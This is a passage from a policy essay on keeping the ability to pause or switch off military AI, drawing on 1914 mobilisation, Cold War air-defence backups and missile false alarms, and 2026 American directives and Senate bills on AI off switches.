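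Trachtenberg partly accepts the timetable argument, calling it "largely correct" that Russia's general mobilisation on 30 July cut short negotiations that might have succeeded. But the negotiations had started only because war had become likely. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, spent most of July assuming that Russia was bluffing. On 29 July he learned that Russia had partly mobilised against Austria, and at three o'clock the next morning he was demanding that Austria accept a negotiated settlement. Russia's general mobilisation the same day left him almost no time to secure one.

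A state that visibly slowed its AI at the start of a crisis might calm its opponent, or might convince it that there was no need to compromise, which complicates the case for an early pause. Trachtenberg thinks nobody could have predicted in 1914 which effect military preparations would have, and there is no reason to think the effect of a pause would be easier to predict.

An announcement of restraint would also be hard to believe. On 30 July 1914, France advised Russia to say it was slowing its preparations for the sake of peace while continuing them. A government that remembered this might well think there was less than a two-thirds chance that its rival had really paused.

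Two other contributors to Jervis and colleagues think Trachtenberg is too lenient on Germany. Dale Copeland argues that its leaders preferred a continental war in 1914 to a limited punishment of Serbia, because they expected Russia to be too strong later. Stephen Schuker holds that Germany's governing elite was the only one looking for an excuse to strike first. If they are right, Germany was not playing the pausing game. A working eastern plan would have given the Kaiser a real choice on 1 August, but a government that wanted the war would not have used it to stop. Fallbacks can therefore do much more to help a state that is afraid than to restrain one that sees an opportunity.

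The example of 1914 only partly supports the fear that a system can become impossible to stop. It shows that a leader can ask for an option and find it unavailable because no fallback was prepared, and that commanders may exaggerate how fixed their arrangements are. It doesn't show that timetables caused the war. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls Tuchman's timetable interpretation mistaken, but adds that it had considerable value during the Cuban missile crisis.

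### The case for speed

Many people who build or use military AI would disagree with the argument so far, because fast software gives leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile will land in 30 minutes. If analysts need 20 minutes to confirm the launch by hand, leaders have 10 minutes to decide what to do. If software confirms it in 2 minutes, they have 28. Pausing the software to protect leaders' judgement would therefore take 18 minutes away from them. Maven's faster satellite pictures help too, because a leader who sees early that a neighbour's tanks are returning to barracks has less reason to panic.

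The argument is convincing when something outside anyone's control, such as a missile's flight time, sets the deadline, but weaker when the enemy's speed sets it. If both sides can prepare a strike in an hour instead of a day, each has to decide within an hour, so better software has left both with less time than before. Even with a fixed deadline, leaders get the extra 18 minutes to think only if the organisation doesn't use them to act sooner, as Vuletić fears it will.

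Speed can also deter attack. An attacker gains from surprise only if the victim's warning system fails, so a better system makes a surprise attack less tempting. Schelling's model illustrates this with a case in which a successful surprise attack is worth as much to the attacker as peace. If each side's warning system catches 50 percent of attacks, both sides will hold back as long as each thinks the other less than 50 percent likely to attack by mistake. If the systems catch 90 percent, that limit rises to 90 percent. Pausing AI that helps detect attacks could therefore invite one by lowering the limit back towards 50 percent.

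Schelling thought a rich state might even benefit from paying to improve its rival's warning system. But he cautioned that some improvements are "perverse", because they change the balance between missed attacks and false alarms so that both sides end up with more false alarms. Faster AI could be a helpful improvement or a perverse one, and its speed alone doesn't determine which.

A force can deter attack without reacting fast. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article for Air Force Magazine, Schelling called for forces that "do not have to go off like a match" in a fireworks factory when the warning lights flash. A force that can survive the first blow has time to wait and check. This lowers D in the pausing rule, and halving D helps as much as a fallback share of 0.5. Submarines, dispersed aircraft and spare headquarters may therefore help a commander who wants to pause as much as a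 room full of analysts would.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that autonomous weapons make threats more credible without a large mobilisation, because they are precise and cheap. A government could therefore also show resolve without the mass call-ups that alarmed Europe in 1914. But mobilisation was slow and at least partly visible, so it gave Bethmann evidence that Russia was serious and a day or two to react. A change in the orders given to a fleet of drones might not give an opponent that evidence or time.

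A more radical objection is that a state may be better off if it can't pause. Schelling describes a threat that works by creating a shared risk of disaster, like rocking a boat until the other passenger gives in. The threat is most effective if the person making it can't easily stop, since only the opponent can then end the danger. A government might likewise want an enemy to believe that the government's automated forces will keep going whatever anyone decides. But Schelling illustrates the idea with a roulette wheel whose odds both sides know, and he warns that too large a risk defeats the purpose. Nobody knows the odds with an AI system in a crisis, because nobody can measure p. And if both governments remove their ability to pause, neither can respond to the other's threat by stopping.

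The deterrence argument is strongest for software that detects attacks and much weaker for software that finds targets, since being able to strike 1,000 targets in a day makes it more rewarding to strike first. The same platform often does both jobs, but they are partly separable, so a commander could pause target generation and leave the warning functions running. That would preserve most of the state's protection against a surprise attack while reducing its own ability to launch one, which can benefit both sides in Schelling's model. If the suspected fault were in a model that both functions share, this would not work, and the commander would have to choose between trusting a doubtful warning and having people keep watch without the model.

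## Backups and false alarms in air defence and missile warning, 1958–1983

The United States first had to plan for losing a computerised command system in the late 1950s, when it had only just built one. SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was a network of computers that tracked aircraft over North America and guided fighters towards Soviet bombers. The Air Force feared that missiles would destroy SAGE at the start of a war, so it built a backup. Two decades later, the computers that warned of missile attack were still running but reported attacks that weren't happening, and officers had minutes to decide whether the warnings were real.

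### What SAGE automated

Before SAGE, radar operators watched their screens for moving echoes and passed each one's position and speed to a plotter, who marked them on an upright sheet of Plexiglas. Other staff compared the track with known flight plans. If nobody could identify the aircraft, a weapons director guided a fighter pilot towards it by radio. *Systems Management Applied to Large Computer Programs in BUIC III* (Searle, Rosove and Sydow, 1969) describes this routine and its main weakness, which was that people couldn't process the data from a large raid fast enough.

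In a SAGE direction centre, a computer plotted radar returns, tracked each aircraft and calculated how to steer a fighter or missile to its target. People at more than 100 consoles started and identified the tracks, assigned the weapons and could intervene at almost any point. SAGE was therefore mostly a decision support system, though it automated far more of the work than its predecessor. The first centre opened in June 1958, and the network was complete in December 1961.

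Each SAGE centre had two computers, one of them on standby in case the other broke down. If a whole centre failed, neighbouring centres could cover its area. If those centres failed too, radar stations could direct the fighters by hand.

None of this would have been much use against missiles. The government had approved SAGE in 1953, four years before the Soviet satellite Sputnik showed that intercontinental missiles were coming. SAGE couldn't detect such missiles, and its direction centres were huge concrete blockhouses visible from miles away. McMullen, in *Command and Control Planning 1958-1965*, a history written for the Air Defense Command, explains that a handful of missiles could have crippled the defences against bombers, and the bombers could then have followed. A strike that destroyed a direction centre's main computer would also have destroyed a standby computer in the same blockhouse.

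The Air Force first proposed building ten new underground centres, each able to do the work of the direction centres subordinate to it. This would have added $272 million to a system that already cost about $2.2 billion, and the Air Force cancelled the plan in March 1960. A Pentagon review the next year recommended keeping SAGE only as a "pre-battle system", meaning one that officials did not expect to survive the first hour of an attack.

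Meanwhile the number of centres that could cover for one another fell. The Air Force had planned 32 direction centres and built 21. To cut yearly spending, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara then had six closed, and the Pentagon proposed closing four more. Each closure removed protection that would have mattered only in a war. General John Gerhart, who led the continental air defences, protested that the four further closures would end almost all of the ability of SAGE centres to cover for a lost neighbour. By 1966 only 14 centres were left, according to Searle and colleagues.

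### BUIC, the backup

In March 1962 the Pentagon approved Back-Up Interceptor Control, or BUIC. Selected radar stations would first go back to directing fighters by hand, and some would later get computers smaller than SAGE's. Planners looked for stations that had good radar coverage, were near fighter bases, and were at least 15 miles from anything the Soviet Union was likely to bomb.

The manual phase was a full reversion, made under nearly ideal conditions. The radars were in place, and the Air Force had done the same work by hand until a few years earlier. Even so, the complete manual network didn't reach initial operating capability until about 1 December 1962, nearly nine months after approval. A change of telephone switching system caused part of the delay. The backup was still unfinished during the Cuban missile crisis in October, though Winkler (1997), in *Searching the Skies*, counts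 the ability to defend against Soviet bombers among the American advantages in that crisis.

It was also smaller than planned, with 25 control centres instead of 27 and fewer radar stations. The first design relied on many Canadian radar stations, but Canada had agreed only in principle, and an American liaison officer in Ottawa warned that the plan "essentially stops at the border". Canada decided to join in February 1963, within weeks of the system becoming fully operational, which was too late for its stations to be included.

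The computerised phase shrank even more. The Pentagon approved 34 stations and the first contract covered equipment for 17, but budget cuts and other factors reduced the total to 13. The Air Force found about $100 million for this phase by buying fewer new radars for the main network, which left SAGE somewhat weaker.

Each of the new computers could follow 40 aircraft and control 10 interceptions at once. In October 1963 Gerhart calculated that the ten centres due by mid-1965 would together control about 100 interceptions, using less than a tenth of the available weapons, and cover less than half of the radar network. That suggests a fallback share f below 0.1, similar to the rough estimate for American targeting on the first day of the Iran war. The true share may have been higher, because SAGE probably couldn't have directed every weapon at once either.

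McMullen recounts that installing a computer to improve the backup would also put a manual control centre out of action for four to seven months. The software was running late, so some computers would then have stood idle for another four or five months. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, wanted the manual system kept going throughout, even in improvised form. It moved stations without a manual control centre to the front of the queue for computers. The Air Defense Command asked its divisions to keep the manual system running as long as they could, and left them to work out how.

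The next version, BUIC III, had roughly twice the capacity. Normally, each backup centre received radar data directly, along with its direction centre's tracks, which its own computer kept up to date. The staff could watch the tracks but could not identify aircraft or commit weapons. If the direction centre went silent, they already had the current picture on their screens and could take over at once, though with 10 or 11 consoles instead of more than 100.

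This arrangement suited the danger BUIC's planners had in mind, in which a direction centre worked accurately until a missile hit it. It was less suitable for a centre that was still running but making errors, because the backup would have taken over its mistaken identifications. Someone who checked the direct radar feed might have noticed the errors.

BUIC was never used in combat. During the 1970s the United States drastically reduced its defences against bombers, and the Air Force closed most of the backup centres. Some SAGE centres outlasted them. FortWiki's *SAGE Direction Centers* gives 1983 as the closing year for the centres at Syracuse, New York, and Fort Lee, Virginia.

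### Missile warning at NORAD

By the late 1970s the United States was more worried about missiles than bombers. Satellites looked for the heat of a launch, and radars on the ground then looked for the missiles themselves. The two methods rely on different physical effects, so something that falsely triggers one, such as a hot spot on the ground, shouldn't trigger the other.

NORAD collected the results in a bunker inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado and sent them to the Pentagon's command centre, a reserve command centre in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. All three also received some sensor data directly.

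Doubtful signals were routine. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) count 147 conferences called between January 1979 and June 1980 to check on a possible threat to North America, or about one every four days. Officers went on only four times to the next stage, a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people. Nobody has ever called a missile attack conference, the final stage, which includes the president.

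### 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a false mass attack, which also appeared at SAC and in the Pentagon. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated an attack for a computer test had somehow reached the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly how this had happened. The press heard instead that someone had loaded the wrong training tape.

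Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Other warning systems showed no launches, and the alarm ended.

The best-known story about that day may actually describe a different false alarm. In 1996 Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, published an account he had heard from Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski said he was woken at three in the morning and told that 250 missiles were coming. A second call raised the number to 2,200, and he was a minute away from ringing Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. The hour and the rising numbers fit the alarm of 3 June 1980 fairly well, which began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington and saw the count go from 200 to 2,020.

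The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the November alarm and wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought that wording insulting. He warned colleagues that such alerts weren't rare and that he found the complacency about them disturbing.

### The faulty component of 1980

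The next alarms came from a small computer that turned NORAD's warning data into messages for the other command posts. It constantly sent test messages to show that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In May 1980 the computer began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the reserve centre's showed 9,000. The alarm ended before anyone could act, but the one on 3 June lasted much longer. The timings below come mainly from *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo in which Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the incidents to Carter.

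| Minutes after the first false display | What happened on 3 June |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, then quickly 200. SAC phones NORAD, which sees no launches. |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles. |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer calls a conference. |
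| Soon after | The screen shows 220 missiles that have supposedly already landed. The officer calls a threat assessment conference. NORAD reports that there is no attack. |
| 32 | The conference ends. |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert. |

SAC's screen cleared between the first two bursts of false data, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed in the aircraft. Hart and Goldwater found that within minutes of the first warning, all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. Their officers had noticed that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, that the numbers didn't develop as they would in a real attack, and that the data showed different attacks at different command posts.

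No bomber moved along the runway, and nobody called the conference that would have included the president. But the incident shows how hard it can be to stop a procedure once it has begun. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The call automatically set off further precautions, including preparations to launch the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening.

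NORAD installed a program to catch the error if it happened again and, on 6 June, ran the system in the same configuration to find the source. The false data returned at 3:38 p.m., and the new program didn't catch them in time. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the reserve centre's showed 2,020. The crews started their engines again. This time NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the display, and SAC ended the alert after 17 minutes.

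Investigators blamed an integrated circuit that cost 46 cents. Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests, but after later analysis a contractor still concluded that it was the cause.

### Switching to the backup computer

After the alarm on 6 June, NORAD made its Mission Essential Backup Computer the main one. Brown wrote in his memo that it could be trusted because its hardware and software were completely different from the main system's. A second copy of the main system would have been quicker to learn but might have had the same flaw. NORAD kept the displays it needed to recognise an attack but lost some that helped officers assess one in detail. The command posts kept voice lines permanently open so that an officer who saw a strange display could ask the others what they saw.

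This replacement took hours, whereas the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude. NORAD was this fast because it had already bought, installed and connected the second machine, and already knew which functions it could do without.

NORAD also gave the test message a different format from an attack warning. The false numbers had never appeared on NORAD's own displays, so it added a screen that showed its staff what it was sending to the other command posts. SAC's duty officers had been instructed to alert the crews at any sign of attack. Under most conditions, they now had to compare NORAD's figures with data directly from the sensors first. This check reduced false starts but used up some of the few minutes in which bombers could escape a real attack.

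The backup was supposed to be temporary, but replacing the main system took far longer than promised. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO, Congress's audit office, judged the main computers inadequate and expected new ones in 1988. In 1982 the Pentagon promised them by 1987. Bowsher (1985), in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, told Congress that they would arrive in 1992 at the earliest. By 1985 NORAD had backup systems that could bypass the main one entirely, so a single failure would no longer black out everything. These backups were less capable than the main system, and false reports had continued.

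Hart and Goldwater partly blamed the government's rules for buying computers, under which upgrading a warning system typically took five to seven years. GAO found no evidence for this and instead blamed divided management and an order that NORAD use standard military computers unsuited to its work. Neither institutional explanation would have helped an officer facing 2,020 missiles on a screen, who depended on whatever backup earlier planners had installed.

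### Stanislav Petrov

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm just after midnight on 26 September 1983. It came at a bad time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the glow of rocket engines.

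Petrov explained the decision in interviews many years later. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense to him. An engineer by training, he also knew that the system was new and didn't fully trust it. The ground radars had also detected no missiles.

The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence than it sounds, because in the first minutes the missiles would still have been below the radars' horizon. Petrov relied mostly on his judgement about how a nuclear war would start, and admitted he had been far from certain. He believed colleagues with a purely military education might have passed the warning on as genuine.

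A retired Soviet general, Yuri Votintsev, publicly described the alarm in the 1990s, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on Petrov's word. But Petrov's word is the only source for his reasoning, his doubts and his guess about his colleagues, and people tend to remember a decision that turned out well as better reasoned than it was. The popular claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war also goes further than the evidence. He had no authority to launch anything, and the leaders who did might have waited for radar data. Still, a confirmed warning would have left them with a frightening report and very little time.

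### Steps that officers could take back

SAC's crews started their engines even when the officers in charge knew the data were doubtful. Hart and Goldwater defend this as prudent. A bomber with its engines running is more likely to escape before the missiles land, and its crew can switch the engines off again. Starting the engines gave SAC time to check the warning because it lowered D, the pausing rule's term for the extra damage an attack would do if the command waited.

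Under a procedure first known as "fail-safe" and later as "positive control", bombers could fly towards the Soviet Union as far as a set point, where they turned back unless they received a coded order to proceed. Commanders could therefore get the aircraft out of danger during an alarm without deciding to attack, and they did not need to reach the crews to call off the mission.

A procedure of this kind reflects a judgement that a mistaken attack is worse than a failure to attack. If the radios failed in a real war, or an enemy jammed the order, the bombers would go home without attacking. The Soviet Union dealt with that danger differently. Its Perimeter system, developed in the 1980s, let a few officers in a bunker launch a retaliatory strike if contact with the country's leaders was lost and there were signs such as nuclear explosions. Missiles add another difficulty, since nobody could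 recall one after launch.

A military could apply the bombers' default to AI functions, so that they stop unless ordered to continue. A headquarters might authorise its software to add targets for six hours, after which it stops unless a commander renews the permission. If an overwhelmed commander forgot about it, the software would pause, whereas under an open-ended permission it would keep adding targets. The drawback is that the software would also stop if the commander were just busy or had died.

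Even when a step can be reversed, as when SAC crews start their engines and are then told to switch them off, the enemy may already have seen it. After the alarms, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and start one of their own. An official couldn't rule it out and said, according to the National Security Archive, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

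### How far the comparison with AI goes

Each of the three famous alarms gave officers a different reason for doubt.

| Alarm | Did the attack look realistic? | What did other sensors show? |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Yes, because the software was simulating one | No launches |
| June 1980 | No, the numbers were random and differed between command posts | No launches |
| September 1983 | No, five missiles were too few | Nothing yet, but it was too early for radars to see them |

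Petrov expected a real American attack to be massive. That reasoning would have failed in November 1979, when the American screens showed a mass attack. In both American false alarms, officers recognised the error by checking what the satellites and radars had reported. They could do this in seconds because the boards that displayed the computer's totals also displayed the sensor reports.

A headquarters that relies on AI may have no such check. NORAD's sensors and main computers were right, and the faulty component affected only the message sent out after the analysis. An image-recognition model that mistakes a grain depot for an ammunition store errs in the analysis itself. Staff can still look at the raw image, but interpreting it takes much more skill than noticing that a row of sensor indicators is blank. If the software has merged 179 sources into one map, an officer may also be unable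 to tell which of them are independent of the doubtful one.

On almost every day of the Cold War, the correct number of incoming missiles was zero, so people were also suspicious of any other number. A targeting staff that receives 340 new targets a day has no reason to be surprised by one more. Targeting is therefore more prone to automation bias than missile warning at NORAD was, although a single mistake has far smaller consequences.

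The Air Force's experience with manual work is also a poor guide to what a military could do today. In 1962 it took most of a year to return radar stations to manual methods it had only just given up. Officers who have never worked without the software would have to learn such methods for the first time.

Some of the engineering lessons apply better to AI. NORAD's backup helped because it was already installed and because it differed from the main system. An armed force could keep a second AI model running beside the first. But two models from different companies may have learned from much the same data and may make the same mistakes, so different software is weaker evidence of independence than it was in 1980. To test for independence, a military would have to give both models the same difficult images and count how often they fail together. Budget decisions can also weaken backups, as they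 did with BUIC, when nearly every such decision between 1960 and 1966 left the defences with less backup.

These cases also give too favourable a picture, because all of them ended well. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war, and that the people in the system had worked as they should. GAO thought the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officers might have been jumpier if the same alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political confrontation. Hart and Goldwater were themselves worried by the confusion that followed the false data on 3 June, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with nonsensical data on their screens.

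Four threat assessment conferences in 18 months all ended well, but this is very little evidence that the system was safe. Even if each had carried a 50 percent chance of disaster, all four would still have ended well one time in 16. The true risk was surely much lower, but the reasons for thinking so come almost entirely from knowing how the system worked. Counts of nuclear alarms are also flawed because a failure might have left nobody to record it.

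Cases that ended badly are easier to find where the stakes are lower. The Patriot crews of 2003 also faced a false track, but they had seconds instead of minutes to decide, and they couldn't call back a missile after firing it.

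## What doctrine and law require when an AI system must be switched off

Since 2020, American policy has required that people be able to switch off a military AI system that misbehaves. None of the main American texts on military AI requires a headquarters to be able to work without the system, though a defence bill in the Senate comes close. Most of the detailed rules concern weapons, and they may not cover software like Maven, which helps people choose targets but doesn't fire at them.

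### The off switch in American policy

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "governable", calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", as quoted in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

The headquarters with the grain depot on its target list would satisfy this principle if its staff could turn off the image-recognition model, even if nobody could then rebuild the list. The principle also covers only unintended behaviour, so it would not apply if the model were working as its developers intended but the government wanted fewer strikes while it negotiated. The same switch might still work in that case, but if its designer was thinking only of malfunctions, it may shut down the whole platform, including the map.

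The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The new version isn't radically different, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons. The directive requires designers to give trained operators clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions". The plural "functions" suggests that operators should be able to stop one function and keep another. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or ask the operator for further input. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development starts, and a similar panel must approve them again before troops receive them.

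The directive does not clearly require a fallback for when a system is switched off. It requires designers to minimise the consequences of failures, which arguably include the gap left by a switched-off system, but its statement of purpose concerns failures "that could lead to unintended engagements", meaning attacks on the wrong target. It also requires "operational resilience", but lists this next to cybersecurity, so the aim seems to be a weapon that keeps working under attack, which does not prepare people to work without it.

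Requiring only this is reasonable for many weapons. If an operator deactivates a faulty drone, the force loses one drone and can send another. It is less reasonable for a Patriot battery, because switching it off immediately exposes the troops it protects, and even less reasonable for a command system that every unit relies on.

### Why rules on weapons may miss the headquarters

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", which leaves out targeting software such as Maven. Suppose Maven labels a grain depot as an ammunition store. An analyst confirms the label, an officer picks an aircraft from a ranked list, and a guided bomb destroys the depot. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Here a person selected the target, so the bomb was at most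 semi-autonomous, and it hit its intended target. Under the directive, the strike would therefore involve no failure, even though Maven mislabeled the depot.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that this focus on the individual weapon is becoming harder to maintain. In the war on Iran, AI automated or advised on steps before and after a weapon was fired. The company Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out actions, and it isn't clear how the directive would categorize them.

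The categories can be unclear even for weapons. In one of Just Security's examples, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks it spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group" an operator has chosen, but it doesn't settle whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one.

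Policy matters as much as engineering. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. A force could remove or restore that requirement by changing its orders. This makes human approval of strikes one of the easiest things to restore in a crisis, provided that the approvers have time to think and evidence besides the software's output.

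The Pentagon responds to such worries by saying that people make the decisions. "AI is not making lethal decisions," Hegseth told senators, ABC17 News reports. The law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting and sets no explicit limits on where AI may help them. This approach makes some sense, because a rule covering everything that informs a strike would also cover weather forecasts and spreadsheets, and it is useful to have one identifiable person who answers for the result.

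A commander can be fully answerable for a strike and still be unable to plan the next one without software. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Governments can write rules that also cover the steps leading up to a decision. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a White House rule that forbids agencies from using AI to remove people from the steps essential to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the rule to warning and intelligence. The rule keeps a person involved, but it doesn't require that the person be able to gather the same information without the AI.

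The 2020 principles also apply broadly, covering the Pentagon's "AI capabilities" in general, so on a plain reading they require Maven to have an off switch. But the senior reviews used to enforce Directive 3000.09 don't cover software that isn't part of a weapon.

### The memoranda of 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting institution, and three days later he launched an "AI Acceleration Strategy", according to The Nation (2026). *The Pentagon's AI-First Doctrine* (2026), from the Israeli security think tank INSS, explains that the strategy assumes future advantage in war will depend largely on how well a state builds algorithms into the core of its military decision-making. Published accounts of the January documents emphasize speed and mention no duty to keep a fallback.

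The strategy might still make models easier to replace. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the strategy's aim as shortening the time needed for tasks such as integrating new models and testing them in operations. A headquarters that can install a new model in days is much better off when the old one goes wrong. But faster installation also lets users rely on the software for more of their work before anyone has measured its effects, and shorter tests leave more faults for users to find.

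Critics were more worried about what the January memo left out. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) states that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the requirement was still in Directive 3000.09 in the summer. Omitting it from a strategy memo doesn't repeal the directive, though it may suggest to officers that their leaders care more about the memo.

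The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine, *Joint Targeting*, in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg first reported the revision from internal documents, and the Beninese news site La Nouvelle Tribune summarised that report in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). Under the existing procedure, a person starts each action. The new doctrine envisages AI starting some steps while a person supervises.

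When a person starts each step, the process pauses if that person does nothing, but when software starts the steps, somebody must remember to pause it, often at the busiest moment. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. That can be true even if the software starts most of the work that leads up to a strike.

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (2026) on 5 June. According to a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the memorandum's aims include adopting AI faster and ensuring that the systems in use are "robust, steerable, controllable". Controlling a system would presumably include being able to stop it, so the memorandum seems to support an off switch, at least in general terms.

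The memorandum goes furthest in protecting the military from having its AI switched off by someone else. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it bars companies from disabling models the government has deployed. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not have disabled Claude anyway. The ban matters more for a model that runs on the supplier's computers, where the company could cut off the service as Microsoft did to the Israeli unit. Even there, the ban offers no protection against a bankruptcy, a severed cable or a faulty update. And if the ban has no exception for safety, a company that discovered a dangerous fault in its model would have to persuade an official to switch the model off.

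### The missing revision of Directive 3000.09

Memorandum 11 also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, as DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports. The 90 days, counted from 5 June, ended on 3 September 2026, but by early December there was still no public sign of a new version. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the text and kept it internal, as it did with *Joint Targeting*. Until a new version appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to the rules.

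Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command that will use these weapons, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat and former Marine, objected to the timetable in a letter to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego fears that an enemy could manipulate hastily fielded systems into killing allied troops or civilians, and that the host country would then expel American forces from its bases. Unusually, he asks explicitly about "AI-enabled decision support systems" as well as weapons. He asks how the Pentagon will prevent mistakes and limit the harm they do, but not how American forces would work if they had to switch the systems off after such an incident, which a host government might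 well demand.

### The bills in Congress

Two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced a bill on 8 June that would turn much of this policy into law. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would require operators to keep a means "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended or illegal behavior", which adds illegal behaviour to the 2020 principle.

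The bill covers both autonomous weapons and "artificial intelligence capabilities", which sounds broad enough to include Maven. But it then exempts a list of "autonomous weapon systems", and the ninth item is systems "that are not weapon systems". Read literally, that item exempts nothing, because every autonomous weapon system is a weapon system. A Pentagon lawyer would probably argue that it copies the exclusion in Directive 3000.09 and exempts all decision support. An opposing lawyer could answer that the exemption covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, so software that only makes recommendations is still subject to the bill. Oddly, under this second reading, a program that only suggests a delivery route would need an off switch, but a logistics agent that places the orders by itself would not.

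Another exemption covers weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks under operator supervision. This seems to describe a Patriot battery in automatic mode, the system that crews failed to stop in 2003. Directive 3000.09 is stricter on this point, because it exempts such weapons only from the senior review and still requires a way for operators to deactivate them.

The bill also sorts AI capabilities into two levels, and the higher one closely matches the problem of dependence. It includes any capability whose failure "would severely affect the ability of the Department to perform the designated mission". A command that put Maven at this level would be admitting that it could not easily work without the system. The extra duty the bill attaches to this level is a privacy impact assessment. The bill does not require a fallback plan, though that would be a natural addition.

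Some of its other clauses would affect replacement. Officials would verify a system once every three years, and a "substantially similar" variant would count as verified. A headquarters could switch at once to another company's language model if it were similar enough, but would otherwise have to wait for a review. In a real conflict, the under secretary for research could also waive an updated legal review. This would speed up an emergency replacement by removing one of the checks that might reveal a problem with the new system.

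The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of this text into its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation bill, the yearly law that sets military policy, and finished the draft on 10 June. Liang reports that the draft adds "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control". No other American wording comes as close to requiring reversion. The wording makes sense for a vehicle or a drone, where an operator can take over the steering. Manual control of a target list is harder to define, because a mechanism can return the work only to people who are there and know how to do it.

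A separate section, from a bill by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, addresses those people. It would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills", but would not set a minimum level of skill. Because Maven is already so widely used, the assessment may also come too late for a before-and-after comparison like the one of the Polish doctors.

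| American text | Off switch | Ability to carry on without the AI | Covers decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI principles, 2020 | Required | Not required | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Required, with clear procedures | Not required | No |
| Memorandum 11, 2026 | Implied by "controllable" | Only a ban on suppliers disabling models | Yes, in general terms |
| Coons and Reed's bill | Required, with exemptions | Not required | Disputable |
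| Senate defence bill, June 2026 | Required | Manual control, and a study of skills | Probably disputable too |

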